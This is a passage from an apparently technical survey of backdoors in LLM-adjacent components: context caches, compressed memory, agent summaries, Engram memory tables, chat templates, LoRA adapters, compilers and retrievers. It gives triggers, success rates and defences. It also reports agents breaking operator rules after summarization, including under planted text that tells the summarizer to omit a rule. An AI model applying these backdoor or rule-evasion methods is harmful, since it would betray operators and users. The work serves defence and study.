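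Hardalov and colleagues write that nobody had explicitly tested such combinations, which overlooks the earlier test of pairs. The two results are still compatible, because interference may grow with the number of caches, and the earlier test measured how well the model predicted given answers, not how often its own answers were correct. If an operator loads several caches and gets wrong answers, tampering is therefore not necessarily the cause.

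Training the caches together largely solves the problem. Hardalov and colleagues loaded other patients' caches alongside the relevant one in a quarter of the training examples, and accuracy with all 20 caches loaded rose to 77.8%. However, each cache then depends on the other documents in the collection, so rebuilding one would require retraining them all.

Their system can also use a retriever to choose which caches to load. The retriever searches the original text, and the software loads the cache associated with the matching document. The model never reads that text, so someone who inspects the searchable documents has not inspected what the model receives. Hardalov and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive content in a trained cache may be difficult to audit or remove.

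### The evidence on backdoors in trained caches

No one appears to have published an experiment that planted a backdoor in a trained context cache. The closest evidence comes from soft prompts, which are short series of learned vectors that software places before the user's text while the model's weights stay fixed. Prefix tuning does the same with keys and values in every layer, and Eyuboglu and colleagues describe their cache training as essentially equivalent to prefix tuning.

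Researchers have studied backdoors in soft prompts since at least *BadPrompt* (2022). In *PoisonPrompt* (2023), two kinds of backdoored soft prompt reached 100% attack success with a LLaMA model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than 10%. One of the two kinds, P-Tuning v2, adds learned vectors at every layer, much as a Cartridge does. The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) describes another method that stores the link between trigger and target label in the soft prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

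The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) covers an attack on prefix tuning. The attacker supplied between 1% and 10% of the training examples, and the resulting prefixes altered the summaries and completions of two small models, T5-small and GPT-2, when the trigger appeared. Standard filters did not detect the poisoned examples.

A single vector can be enough to backdoor a model. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) trained one and stored it in the model file as the representation of a chosen token. Vicuna-7B then produced the attacker's sentence in 999 of 1,000 trials with that token present, although the rest of the model was unchanged. A check of the whole model file would detect this change, but it would not detect a change to a separately stored cache.

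A backdoor can also pass from the model to whatever someone trains on top of it. The attack in *LMSanitator* (2023) puts a backdoor in a base model that still works after a customer tunes a soft prompt for a task the attacker did not know about. Similarly, a cache trained without tampering would presumably not make a backdoored model safe.

These experiments show that a few learned vectors in front of an unchanged model can hold conditional behaviour. Extending that to document caches is an inference. Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor could coexist with the contents of a long document, or whether it would work reliably in open-ended conversation, since the strongest results involve classification or a fixed sentence. There is probably enough space for one, because even the 52-megabyte cache holds about 26 million 16-bit numbers. As the next section explains, Fogel and colleagues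 planted a backdoor in another store of learned vectors, the memory table. Operators should therefore assume that a cache from an outside supplier could carry a backdoor, though its likely success rate and dormancy are unknown.

### Refusals after compression

Compression can also change a model's behaviour without an attacker. Encoders such as ICAE learn to preserve a text's meaning, but their training does not reward preserving whatever makes a model refuse a harmful request. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested the effect by giving each model 156 harmful requests, first as text and then in compressed form.

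| Model and encoder | Refused as text | Refused when compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.82% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.51% | 8.97% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.44% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.15% | 36.54% |

Nguyen and Lin made the test deliberately severe by compressing the entire request, whereas most systems compress a document and leave the user's question as text. The figures therefore do not predict how often a normal document assistant would fail to refuse. They are most relevant to software that passes only compressed vectors to the model.

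To find the cause, Nguyen and Lin estimated a refusal direction in each layer, the direction along which the model's internal state differs between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Uncompressed harmful requests scored high along this direction. The same requests compressed with ICAE scored below zero, as harmless requests do. Compression preserved the content of the requests but removed the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal.

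The proposed repair, Memory Steering, adds a learned vector to the parts of the compressed memory that a small classifier flags as harmful. At the strongest setting, it raised Mistral's refusal rate on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 20.38% to 81.15%. The rate without compression was 62.69%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero. Because the repair changes only the compressed memory, these results also show how much the model's behaviour depends on those few vectors, so write access to them deserves the same protection as write access to the model.

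Ma and colleagues tested how compressing the cache affects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They found that compression can make jailbreaks more or less successful. One type of jailbreak adds automatically optimised text to a harmful request. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 54% of the time with a full cache, but only 16% to 32% of the time when SnapKV compressed the cache. The added text draws attention away from the request, so SnapKV drops parts of the request as unimportant. This protection is accidental and does not extend to every attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, HijackKV's poisoned cache entries survived compression.

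Merging had the opposite effect on a jailbreak that puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt. The jailbreak's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 0% with a full cache to 34% with CaM, but stayed at 0% with SnapKV. The rate changed little for Mistral and Qwen models. On Llama-2-7B, merging in only the first layer raised the rate to 6%, and merging in the first two layers raised it to the full 34%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to CaM merging the values of many early tokens into a few later ones, which distorts everything the deeper layers compute.

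Their repair, Safe-CAM, makes each attention head less likely to merge the more it has already done so:

$$P_h = \frac{P_h^{\text{base}}}{1 + \eta\, n_h}$$

$n_h$ is the number of earlier merges in the head. With $\eta$ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the probability falls to half its initial value after ten merges and to a tenth after 90. Safe-CAM returned the jailbreak's success rate to 0%, but the test used only 50 requests, so the true rate could still be several percent.

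Safe-CAM also restored much of the model's ordinary ability. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Llama-2 scored 31.25 with a full cache, 2.00 with plain merging and 26.23 with Safe-CAM. Plain merging damaged the model so badly that an operator would probably have noticed from its ordinary answers. This makes the loss of refusals less worrying than it would be if the model's other abilities had stayed intact.

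### Rules lost in agent summaries

Summaries can drop some instructions while keeping other information. Suppose a company tells its agent at the start of a session never to email anyone outside the company. Hours later, the software summarises the older messages to save space, and the summary covers the task but omits the rule. When someone then asks the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer, it does so.

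Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often models break an earlier rule after the conversation is summarized. Seven models each faced nine tasks in which a rule early in the session prohibited a later request. No model broke a rule when it could see the full conversation. After the conversation was summarized once, the models broke the rule in 30% of trials, with rates from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the models had never received the rule, they carried out the same requests in 47% of trials.

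The missing rule explains most of the effect. Across 405 shortened contexts from five of the models, including some that Chen had tried to manipulate, agents broke no rules in the 90 where the rule survived and broke them in 38% of the rest. A further test on one model, GLM-5.1, separated the effect of the omission from that of the conversation's length. GLM broke no rules in a long, unsummarised conversation. It broke them in 60% of trials with a summary that left the rule out, and in none once Chen put the rule back.

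The choice of summarising model mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4. When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Rules in the system message were safe because the software did not summarise that message, while rules in user instructions, memory entries and tool results were not. The problem also appeared in widely used agent software. With LangMem's summarising component, one model broke rules in 95% of 20 trials and another in 70% of 20.

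An attacker can encourage the omission by planting text, for example in a document the agent reads, that tells the summarising model to leave the rule out. Averaged over the seven models, a fixed version of this attack produced violations in 28% of trials, compared with 30% without an attacker, but it raised GLM's rate from 0% to 22%. When Chen tried several wordings and kept the best one for each model, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 65%, though a long document with no such instruction had already produced 40%. The attack resembles a backdoor in that the planted text has no visible effect until the software writes a summary, but it is not one in the strict sense because it removes a safeguard rather than adding a hidden response to a chosen trigger.

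Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, keeps each rule outside the summary and reinserts it verbatim after every round of summarising. It added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models, with and without the fixed attacks. Agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the repeated rule did not make them overcautious. However, a later message forged to look like the operator cancelling the rule still led to violations in 17% of trials, or 10% when the pinned rule stated that messages in the conversation could not override it. Preventing these violations would require verifying the operator's instructions outside the conversation.

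### Testing with compression switched on

Some backdoors need compression to activate. Software that serves vision-language models often compresses an image by discarding most of the tokens that represent it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a model with a backdoor in its weights that needs both this compression and a visual trigger. On an image-captioning benchmark, the model produced the attacker's phrase for 0.26% of triggered images when it read all the image tokens, and for at least 92.58% under each of seven compression methods.

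The reason is partly a matter of proportion. If a trigger occupies a set $T$ of the $N$ image tokens, and compression keeps a set $R$ of $k$ tokens, the trigger's share of the image changes as follows:

$$\frac{|T|}{N} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|T \cap R|}{k}$$

A 4-token trigger in a 576-token image would make up 0.7% of the image's tokens. If compression kept 64 tokens, including all 4 from the trigger, the trigger's share would rise ninefold to 6.25%. The trigger used in the experiment was larger, at 29 tokens, and compression discarded some of them. In one example image, the trigger never made up more than 11% of the retained tokens, but its share of the model's attention to the image rose from 15% to 59%.

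An operator who tests a model with compression off but serves it with compression on could miss the backdoor. The test needs to use the same compression method and retain the same number of tokens as the live system. Even then, detection is not guaranteed. Six detectors tried to tell triggered images from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.67 when the model read every token, and from 0.60 to 0.89 with compression on.

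Tests of agents also need to run past the first summary. In Chen's experiments, every model followed every rule until the software wrote its first summary, so a test that ended earlier would have shown no violations.

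## Memory tables, templates and adapters loaded beside the main weights

An operator who checks only the main weights can miss a backdoor in the memory tables, chat templates or adapters that load beside them. A check of the weights also doesn't cover compilation, which converts the model into faster code before it runs.

### Gated memory

A transformer often uses several early layers to recognize that the tokens of a name belong together, although the result is the same each time the name appears. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced some of this computation with a lookup module called Engram. The module comes from Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek.

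At each token, Engram takes the short sequences that end there, such as the last two tokens and the last three. A hash function converts each sequence into a row number in a table of learned vectors. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. Engram uses several tables with different hash functions so that two sequences that share a row in one table rarely share one in all of them. It joins the retrieved rows into a single vector, $e_t$.

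This vector is the same wherever the sequence appears, so it may not suit the context. A gate, $\alpha_t$, sets how much of it the model uses:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal state at the token, a vector of $d$ numbers that reflects the preceding text, and $W_K$ is a learned matrix. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ignoring some learned scaling factors, the fraction equals $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If $d$ is 256, a cosine of 0.25 gives a gate value of 0.98 and a cosine of −0.25 gives 0.02, so a moderate change in angle can open or close the gate.

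A second matrix, $W_V$, turns the retrieved vector into content that the module adds to the internal state:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t + c_t$$

The last term, $c_t$, mixes in gated content from a few nearby positions. All later layers receive the changed state. $W_K$, $W_V$ and the module's few other weights are the fusion parameters, which connect the tables to the rest of the model.

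Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with one without it that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The design also saves expensive accelerator memory, because the tables can stay in ordinary server memory. A row's address depends only on the tokens, so the server can work out which rows it needs before the model starts computing and fetch them while the accelerator works on earlier layers. Storing a 100-billion-parameter table this way added less than 3% overhead.

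Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a related design called Per-Layer Embedding. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), the main model has 125 billion parameters, and a single memory layer near its start reads from tables with another 51 billion. The model carries its internal state in four parallel streams, and the memory layer computes a gate score $s$ for each. It makes extreme scores less extreme by replacing $s$ with $\mathrm{sign}(s)\sqrt{|s|}$ before applying $\sigma$.

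Fogel and colleagues argue that separate storage gives attackers an easier way in, because operators tend to guard the main weights closely but may keep tables in cloud storage that other software can write to, or refresh them automatically. This argument is about likely practice and is not based on a survey of operators. It also applies less to Qwen, whose tables and fusion parameters come in the same files as the other weights, so an attacker has to alter the model download to tamper with them before loading.

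### BadEngram in a small model

Fogel and colleagues' attack, BadEngram, changes only the memory tables, the fusion parameters or both. To find out how such a backdoor works, they first built a model with 14.2 million parameters and an Engram module in each of its four layers. The model had to choose one of five tools, and the first token of the input determined the correct tool. The backdoor made it choose the attacker's tool when a six-token trigger appeared later in the input. They paired each test input with another that was identical except for the trigger.

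The main version of the attack changed the fusion parameters and 72 table rows. Six tokens contain five consecutive pairs and four consecutive triples, and each of the four layers looked up each pair and triple in two tables, which gives 4 × 2 × (5 + 4) = 72. Averaged over three training runs, the attack succeeded in 96.6% of triggered trials and had a false activation rate of 0.1%.

Fogel and colleagues then kept the trigger in the input and replaced one part of the altered memory's computation at a time with its clean counterpart:

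| Part replaced | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.6% |
| Row addresses, taken from the twin without the trigger | 0.13% |
| Retrieved rows, taken from the clean tables | 0.15% |
| Memory output around the trigger | 0.08% |
| Gate computation | 95.1% |
| Content that the gate admits | 8.9% |

Closing the gates over the trigger also reduced the attack's success rate to 0.32%. The rest of the model still received the trigger in all these tests, so the backdoor depended on the memory lookup. As further evidence, inserting the altered memory's output around the trigger into a clean model made the attack succeed 70.8% of the time.

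The lookup recognised the trigger, because only those tokens in that order led to enough of the altered rows. Reversing the tokens reduced success to 0.12%, but the first five of the six still worked 80% of the time, so a defender searching for this kind of trigger would not need to find it exactly. The gate had to be open for the attack to work, but it did not detect the trigger. Its average value over the trigger was about 0.57 in the clean model and 0.68, 0.52 and 0.55 in the three altered ones, so a monitor that looked for unusually open gates would have found no consistent sign of the attack.

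Ordinary inputs also reached the altered rows, because unrelated sequences share rows. Each input caused about 1,000 lookups in tables with a total of about 131,000 rows, so by chance it would reach the 72 altered rows about 0.56 times on average. The measured average was 0.55, and 42% of ordinary inputs reached at least one altered row. Reaching one or two almost never activated the backdoor. When the attack could change about 39,000 rows, each input reached them about 300 times. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 99.6% to 89.3%, and the attack succeeded no more often. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to change very few rows.

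Changing only the fusion parameters, with every table row frozen, gave 90.3% success and 0.42% false activation. Success was 30% in a single run that changed only the 72 rows.

### BadEngram in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

In the full-size model, Fogel and colleagues again left the tables unchanged. They changed 32.8 million fusion parameters, or 0.019% of the model's 176 billion. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The researchers trained one version for each of two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested them on 115 and 50 held-out requests, respectively. Every request came inside a jailbreak prompt.

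The evaluation tested the clean and altered models, each with and without the trigger. This design comes from the same group's research on chat templates. The last two columns give the share of requests that produced a genuinely harmful answer.

| Model | Trigger | What the condition measures | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Absent | How often the model normally complies | 1.7% | 0.0% |
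| Clean | Present | Whether the trigger text has an effect by itself | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Absent | Dormancy | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Present | Attack success | 47.8% | 64.0% |

If $R$ is the rate in each condition, the effect that requires both the alteration and the trigger is

$$(R_{\text{altered, trigger}} - R_{\text{altered, none}}) - (R_{\text{clean, trigger}} - R_{\text{clean, none}})$$

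For HarmBench this is (47.8 − 0.9) − (3.5 − 1.7) = 45.1 percentage points. The clean conditions matter more when a model often misbehaves anyway. In another experiment, the researchers attached an Engram module to an older DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters. With the trigger, the altered model gave harmful answers to 79.5% of requests, a higher rate than in the attack on Qwen. But the clean model already complied with 27.3% of requests, and the altered model complied with 23.9% without the trigger, so the effect was about 56 points.

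An AI judge classified the answers. Excluding those that merely restated the request reduced the AdvBench rate from 84% to 64%. A person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with the judge about two. A second, unrelated trigger worked on 67.0% of HarmBench requests, and the model gave no harmful answers without it, so the result does not depend on one unusual phrase. The evidence that the backdoor stays dormant without its trigger is weaker because the samples are small. With zero harmful answers to 50 requests, the true rate could still be about 6%. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench version scored 84% and the clean model 87%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

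Fogel and colleagues did not repeat the replacement experiments on Qwen, so the explanation of how the backdoor works there is inferred from the small model. The practical threat is also narrower than the success rates might suggest, because someone who only wants harmful answers can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. The backdoor offers an advantage over this when another organisation deploys the altered model, because anyone who knows the trigger can then bypass the refusals in that organisation's service.

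### Checking the whole memory subsystem

BadEngram's attack on Qwen changed only the fusion parameters, so checking the tables and main weights would not catch it. Reinstalling clean tables reduced the success rate of the main attack on the small model to 0.1%, because that attack needed both the altered rows and the altered fusion parameters. Clean tables would not stop the version that changed only the fusion parameters.

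Fogel and colleagues therefore supply a verifier that checks every model file and any memory file distributed separately. The publisher signs a manifest that lists a hash of each file and records which version of the model each memory file belongs to. Before the model is loaded, the verifier checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects any missing, added or changed file. In a test on the full Qwen model, it accepted the original and rejected the attacked copy, identifying the six groups of parameters that the attack had changed.

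The verifier detects changes made after signing. It cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it, a compromised signing system, or a change to the tables in server memory after the check. Fogel and colleagues suggest a compromised build pipeline as one route for the Qwen attack, in which the pipeline alters the files and signs them again. If the pipeline holds the publisher's real key, the altered model will pass verification.

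### Chat templates

A backdoored chat template needs no learned parameters. In the attack by Fogel and colleagues, an attacker adds fewer than ten lines to the template in a model file and republishes the file. Whenever the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the template places a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Without the phrase, it produces exactly the same prompt as the original template, so no number of tests without the trigger can reveal the backdoor through the model's answers.

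The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with 500 questions in each of the four conditions. When the hidden instruction was to make plausible errors, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal with only the trigger or only the altered template. A different instruction, to include the attacker's web address, worked 90% of the time when the address was visible and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address in the other three conditions. Results differed by less than 5% on average across four serving programs, as expected when each gives the model the same altered prompt.

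Templates can also redirect agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the attacker's action occurred in 61% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. The rate was much lower with Qwen3-8B, at 19%, but the model had not recognised the attack. In most failed attacks, it either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to a test server in all four triggered trials and completed each purchase normally.

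Defences against prompt injection gave little protection because they guard against text from users, tools and web pages, while the template's instruction arrives as part of the system prompt. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. These scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and the altered template is ordinary template code. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

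The simplest remedy is to compare the template line by line with the one the original developer published. This reveals any added code, but it also flags legitimate changes, and many organisations customise their templates. A more selective scanner could search for code that tests the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction, since the attack needs both. Fogel and colleagues report that such rules would have flagged both altered files from their agent demonstrations, though an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the code. Human review may also be practical, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

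*BadTemplate* (2026) presents a separate attack of this type, which also inserts backdoor instructions into the system prompt without any retraining.

### Adapters

The most common type of adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + s\,A^{\top}B$$

Here $s$ is a scaling constant, and $A$ and $B$ each have only $r$ rows. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter with $r$ = 8 needs 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. People share these small files widely, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users can download and run them without institutional review. If an operator loads an adapter separately, the main weights still match their trusted copy.

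Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of a malicious adapter in *The Philosopher's Stone*. They attached it to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could run commands on a computer. Across 100 wordings of a request to install a particular program, the model issued a working command to download and run the attacker's script in up to 86% of cases. The script was a harmless stand-in. Unrelated requests never produced the command. The same method failed in a test meant to make the model send phishing emails, although simpler data poisoning produced the attacker's text in up to 63% of those trials.

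The method behind the 86% result also lets an attacker exploit an existing adapter's reputation. The attacker trains a heavily poisoned adapter on unrelated data, then adds its weights to those of a popular adapter. This doesn't require the popular adapter's training data, and the combined adapter keeps most of the popular one's usefulness. Good benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that an adapter is safe. Across the adapters that Dong and colleagues trained to spread false information, the attacker's keywords appeared in fewer than 1% of answers to ordinary questions.

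Dong and colleagues tried three defences. They first looked for unusual patterns in the adapter's matrices, but the patterns they found reflected training settings, not poisoning. Next, they sent the model 600 prompts of the kind the backdoor targeted, but without the trigger. At most 22 of these prompts (3.7%) drew the attacker's keywords, and usually 1% or fewer did. The 22 successful prompts resembled the real trigger, so they suggest refining such prompts step by step to recover it. Finally, they trained the adapter further on clean data, but the backdoor was still highly effective after twice the usual amount of training.

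Three papers from 2026 extend both the attacks and the defences. *Unreal Thinking* considers an adapter that its maker advertises as improving reasoning but that takes over the model's written reasoning when a trigger appears. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor an adapter, and studies how far activation extends beyond the exact trigger used in training. *LoRA-Patch* offers a defence that works without knowing the trigger, using the refusal direction, which Nguyen and Lin also measured, to suppress unsafe outputs from a suspect adapter. This suits backdoors that disable refusals, but an adapter that recommends the wrong medicine might not affect the refusal direction and so could escape the defence.

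### Compilation

Operators often compile a model before serving it, which combines and reorders its calculations to make them faster. A malicious compiler can insert a backdoor during this step, as *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrated for models that process images and text. The backdoor exists only in the compiled code, so checking the weights would not reveal it. *ImpNet* concluded that a defender would have to search the machine code.

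A compiler that has not been tampered with can also activate a backdoor hidden in the model. Computers round the result of each calculation, so a compiler that reorders operations can slightly change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. These differences are normally harmless, but an attacker can prepare a model to amplify them. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that six models prepared this way behaved like clean ones before compilation, but the trigger worked every time afterwards. It also reports naturally occurring triggers in 31 of 100 real-world models.

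Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the attack to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker edits the weights or supplies an adapter, without changing the compiler. The edit exploits a small but consistent difference between compiled and uncompiled execution, pushing the two results to opposite sides of a threshold inside the model. The attacker also retrains later layers to turn this difference into different answers. Comparing every parameter with a trusted copy would expose the edit, but behavioural tests on the uncompiled model could easily miss it.

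The backdoor needs both a trigger in the text and compiled execution. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker's answer appeared in 64% of trials when the edited model was compiled and received the trigger. It never appeared in the other seven combinations of edited or original weights, trigger or no trigger, and compiled or uncompiled. The four-condition design would need eight conditions here, and a test without compilation would have shown no difference between the edited and original models.

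Across all seven models and four types of task, the attack succeeded in 85.1% of triggered trials with Inductor, PyTorch's standard compiler. It succeeded in 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which mainly changes how the software schedules work on the chip, and in 95.4% with 8-bit quantisation, which alters the arithmetic more. An attack prepared for Inductor still worked in 55.3% of trials on vLLM, though results varied greatly between models. The attacker therefore does not need to know the exact serving setup, but a mismatch makes the attack less reliable.

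Wang and colleagues tested three defences against the Inductor version. Adding random noise to the input reduced average success from 85.0% to 47.1%, but barely affected one model. Higher-precision arithmetic left success at 77.1%, but made the backdoor much easier to notice for an auditor who had the trigger. With the trigger present, the uncompiled model's rate of normal answers fell from 89.1% to 23.0%. Further training the later layers on a small trusted dataset worked best, reducing success to 0.6% without harming ordinary accuracy. Similar training had failed against Dong and colleagues' adapters. It may have worked here because the compilation backdoor relies on later layers responding to a very small numerical difference, which even modest retraining may disrupt.

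## Backdoored retrieval models

An attacker who alters the retriever, which chooses the documents an assistant reads, can change the assistant's answers without modifying the main model or anything loaded alongside it. Most published attacks also require the attacker to add a document to the collection, but the most recent one works on a collection the attacker hasn't modified.

### How a retriever learns to rank

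A dense retriever, the kind that compares embeddings, usually has two encoders. One, $E_q$, turns a query into a vector, and the other, $E_d$, does the same for a document. The score of document $d$ for query $q$ is often the inner product of the two vectors:

$$s(q,d) = E_q(q) \cdot E_d(d)$$

This equals the cosine when both vectors have length 1. Developers train the encoders on pairs, each made up of a query and a document that answers it, along with some wrong documents. For each query, training reduces the contrastive loss

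$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau) + \sum_{d^-} \exp(s(q,d^-)/\tau)}$$

Here $d^+$ is the right document, each $d^-$ is a wrong one, and $\tau$ sets how much a difference in scores matters. Suppose the right document scores 2, two wrong ones score 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 1. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the right document's score to 4, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

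The wrong documents are either the right documents for other queries in the same training batch or hard negatives, which resemble the query but do not answer it. Training on hard negatives helps the retriever make finer distinctions.

An attacker who trains the retriever has two aims. For ordinary queries, the right document should still come first. For triggered queries, the attacker's choice should come first instead. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the combined loss as

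$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

The aims compete because the same weights have to serve both. If $\lambda$ is too small, the backdoor is unreliable, and if it is too large, ordinary rankings may get worse and reveal the backdoor.

A toy example with two-number vectors shows how one retriever can rank documents normally for ordinary questions but wrongly for those containing a trigger. The leave policy has the vector (1, 0) and the canteen menu has (0, 1). A question about leave also has the vector (1, 0), so the policy scores 1 and the menu scores 0. The altered query encoder adds 3 to the second number only when the question contains the trigger. The question's vector then becomes (1, 3), so the policy still scores 1, but the menu scores 3 and ranks first. The document vectors don't change, so someone who inspected only the index would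 find nothing wrong.

### Attacks that need a planted document

The early attacks all combined an altered retriever with planted text. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, presented BaD-DPR, a retriever that favours the attacker's passages when a query contains grammatical errors. A few months later, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, considered a supplier who delivers an altered retriever with a database that contains the attacker's texts. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, then presented an attack that needs only one planted document, which the retriever returns for any query about a chosen topic. Later attacks had other goals. Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, in *Your RAG is Unfair*, used a backdoor to produce social bias instead of false facts, while *DisarmRAG* (2025)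 edited a retriever to return instructions that stop the main model from correcting false information. In September 2026, *Backdoor in the Loop* presented an attack that needs no planted document.

Few papers have studied backdoored retrieval models so far. Of the 64 attack papers in the retrieval-security survey by Xu and colleagues, only five describe attacks that act first on retrieval, and two of those, *TrojanRAG* and *Your RAG is Unfair*, alter the retriever. The survey classifies Clop and Teglia's attack as content poisoning.

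Long and colleagues assumed an attacker who can contribute training data and add text to the searchable collection, but has no access to the retriever. They put grammatical errors into both the query and the correct passage in a fifth of the training pairs, so the retriever learned to treat errors on both sides as a sign of a match. They then put errors into 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the collection, or 0.048%, to represent the attacker's text. Across five sets of questions, between 9% and 52% of queries with errors returned at least one of these passages in the top five results. For error-free queries, the rate was at most 1.5%, and accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of a clean retriever's. The main comparison does not include a clean retriever given queries with errors, so it cannot show how much of the effect would occur without the backdoor.

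The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on how the victim trained the retriever. On one question set, 3% of queries with errors returned an attacker's passage when all the wrong documents used in training came from the same batch. The rate was 12.5% with an even mix of batch documents and hard negatives, and 60% with hard negatives alone. Long and colleagues attribute this to the other altered passages in a batch, which teach the retriever that two texts with errors can be unrelated. Hard negatives are mostly error-free, so they don't teach this. The backdoor with the highest success rate was also the easiest to notice, because 14% of error-free queries returned an attacker's passage too. Rewording each query before the search removes the errors but can change what the user asked.

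In Clop and Teglia's attack, the victim fine-tunes a clean retriever on the attacker's dataset, which pairs queries about one topic with a planted document. Ordinary users then trigger the backdoor by asking about that topic. In tests on Alzheimer's disease and nutrition, the planted document ranked first for 97% to 100% of queries on the topic. When the researchers planted documents but left the retriever clean, a planted document ranked first for 6% to 63% of queries.

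Fine-tuning on the poisoned dataset also improved ordinary rankings about as much as fine-tuning on clean data did. On a medical collection, the share of ordinary queries for which a relevant document ranked first rose from 48% to 51% or 52%. A developer who checked only this measure would conclude that the training had worked.

The planted document contained an instruction to recommend a link or a food delivery service. Llama-3 and Mistral followed it in 91% to 100% of trials, but Vicuna's rate ranged from 17% to 92% and often fell as the number of retrieved documents grew. An attacker who controls the top result is therefore not guaranteed to control the answer. Clop and Teglia acknowledge that the attack is hard to set up because the victim must adopt both the attacker's document and the attacker's training data.

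Cheng, Ding and colleagues found that, across four question sets, Vicuna gave exactly the attacker's answer to 75% to 90% of triggered questions, compared with 4% to 7% when it used a clean retriever and database. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within three percentage points of normal. They suggest that anyone who receives a ready-made database should check its embeddings for unusual clusters, and that a model could combine answers from several knowledge sources by voting.

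### An agent searching an untouched collection

Many newer systems use a search agent that reads the first results, writes a follow-up query and repeats this until it decides to answer. The attacker cannot choose the follow-up queries, so misranking documents in one search may not affect the final answer. But the agent bases each new query on what it has read, so bad results can also misdirect its later searches.

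Xu, Hua and Xiao backdoored only the retriever of such an agent. The victim downloads the retriever, builds its own index from documents the attacker cannot edit, and runs an unmodified agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The experiments used two retrievers (E5 and Contriever), a Wikipedia collection, and 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. TriviaQA questions often need only one document, unlike those in HotpotQA.

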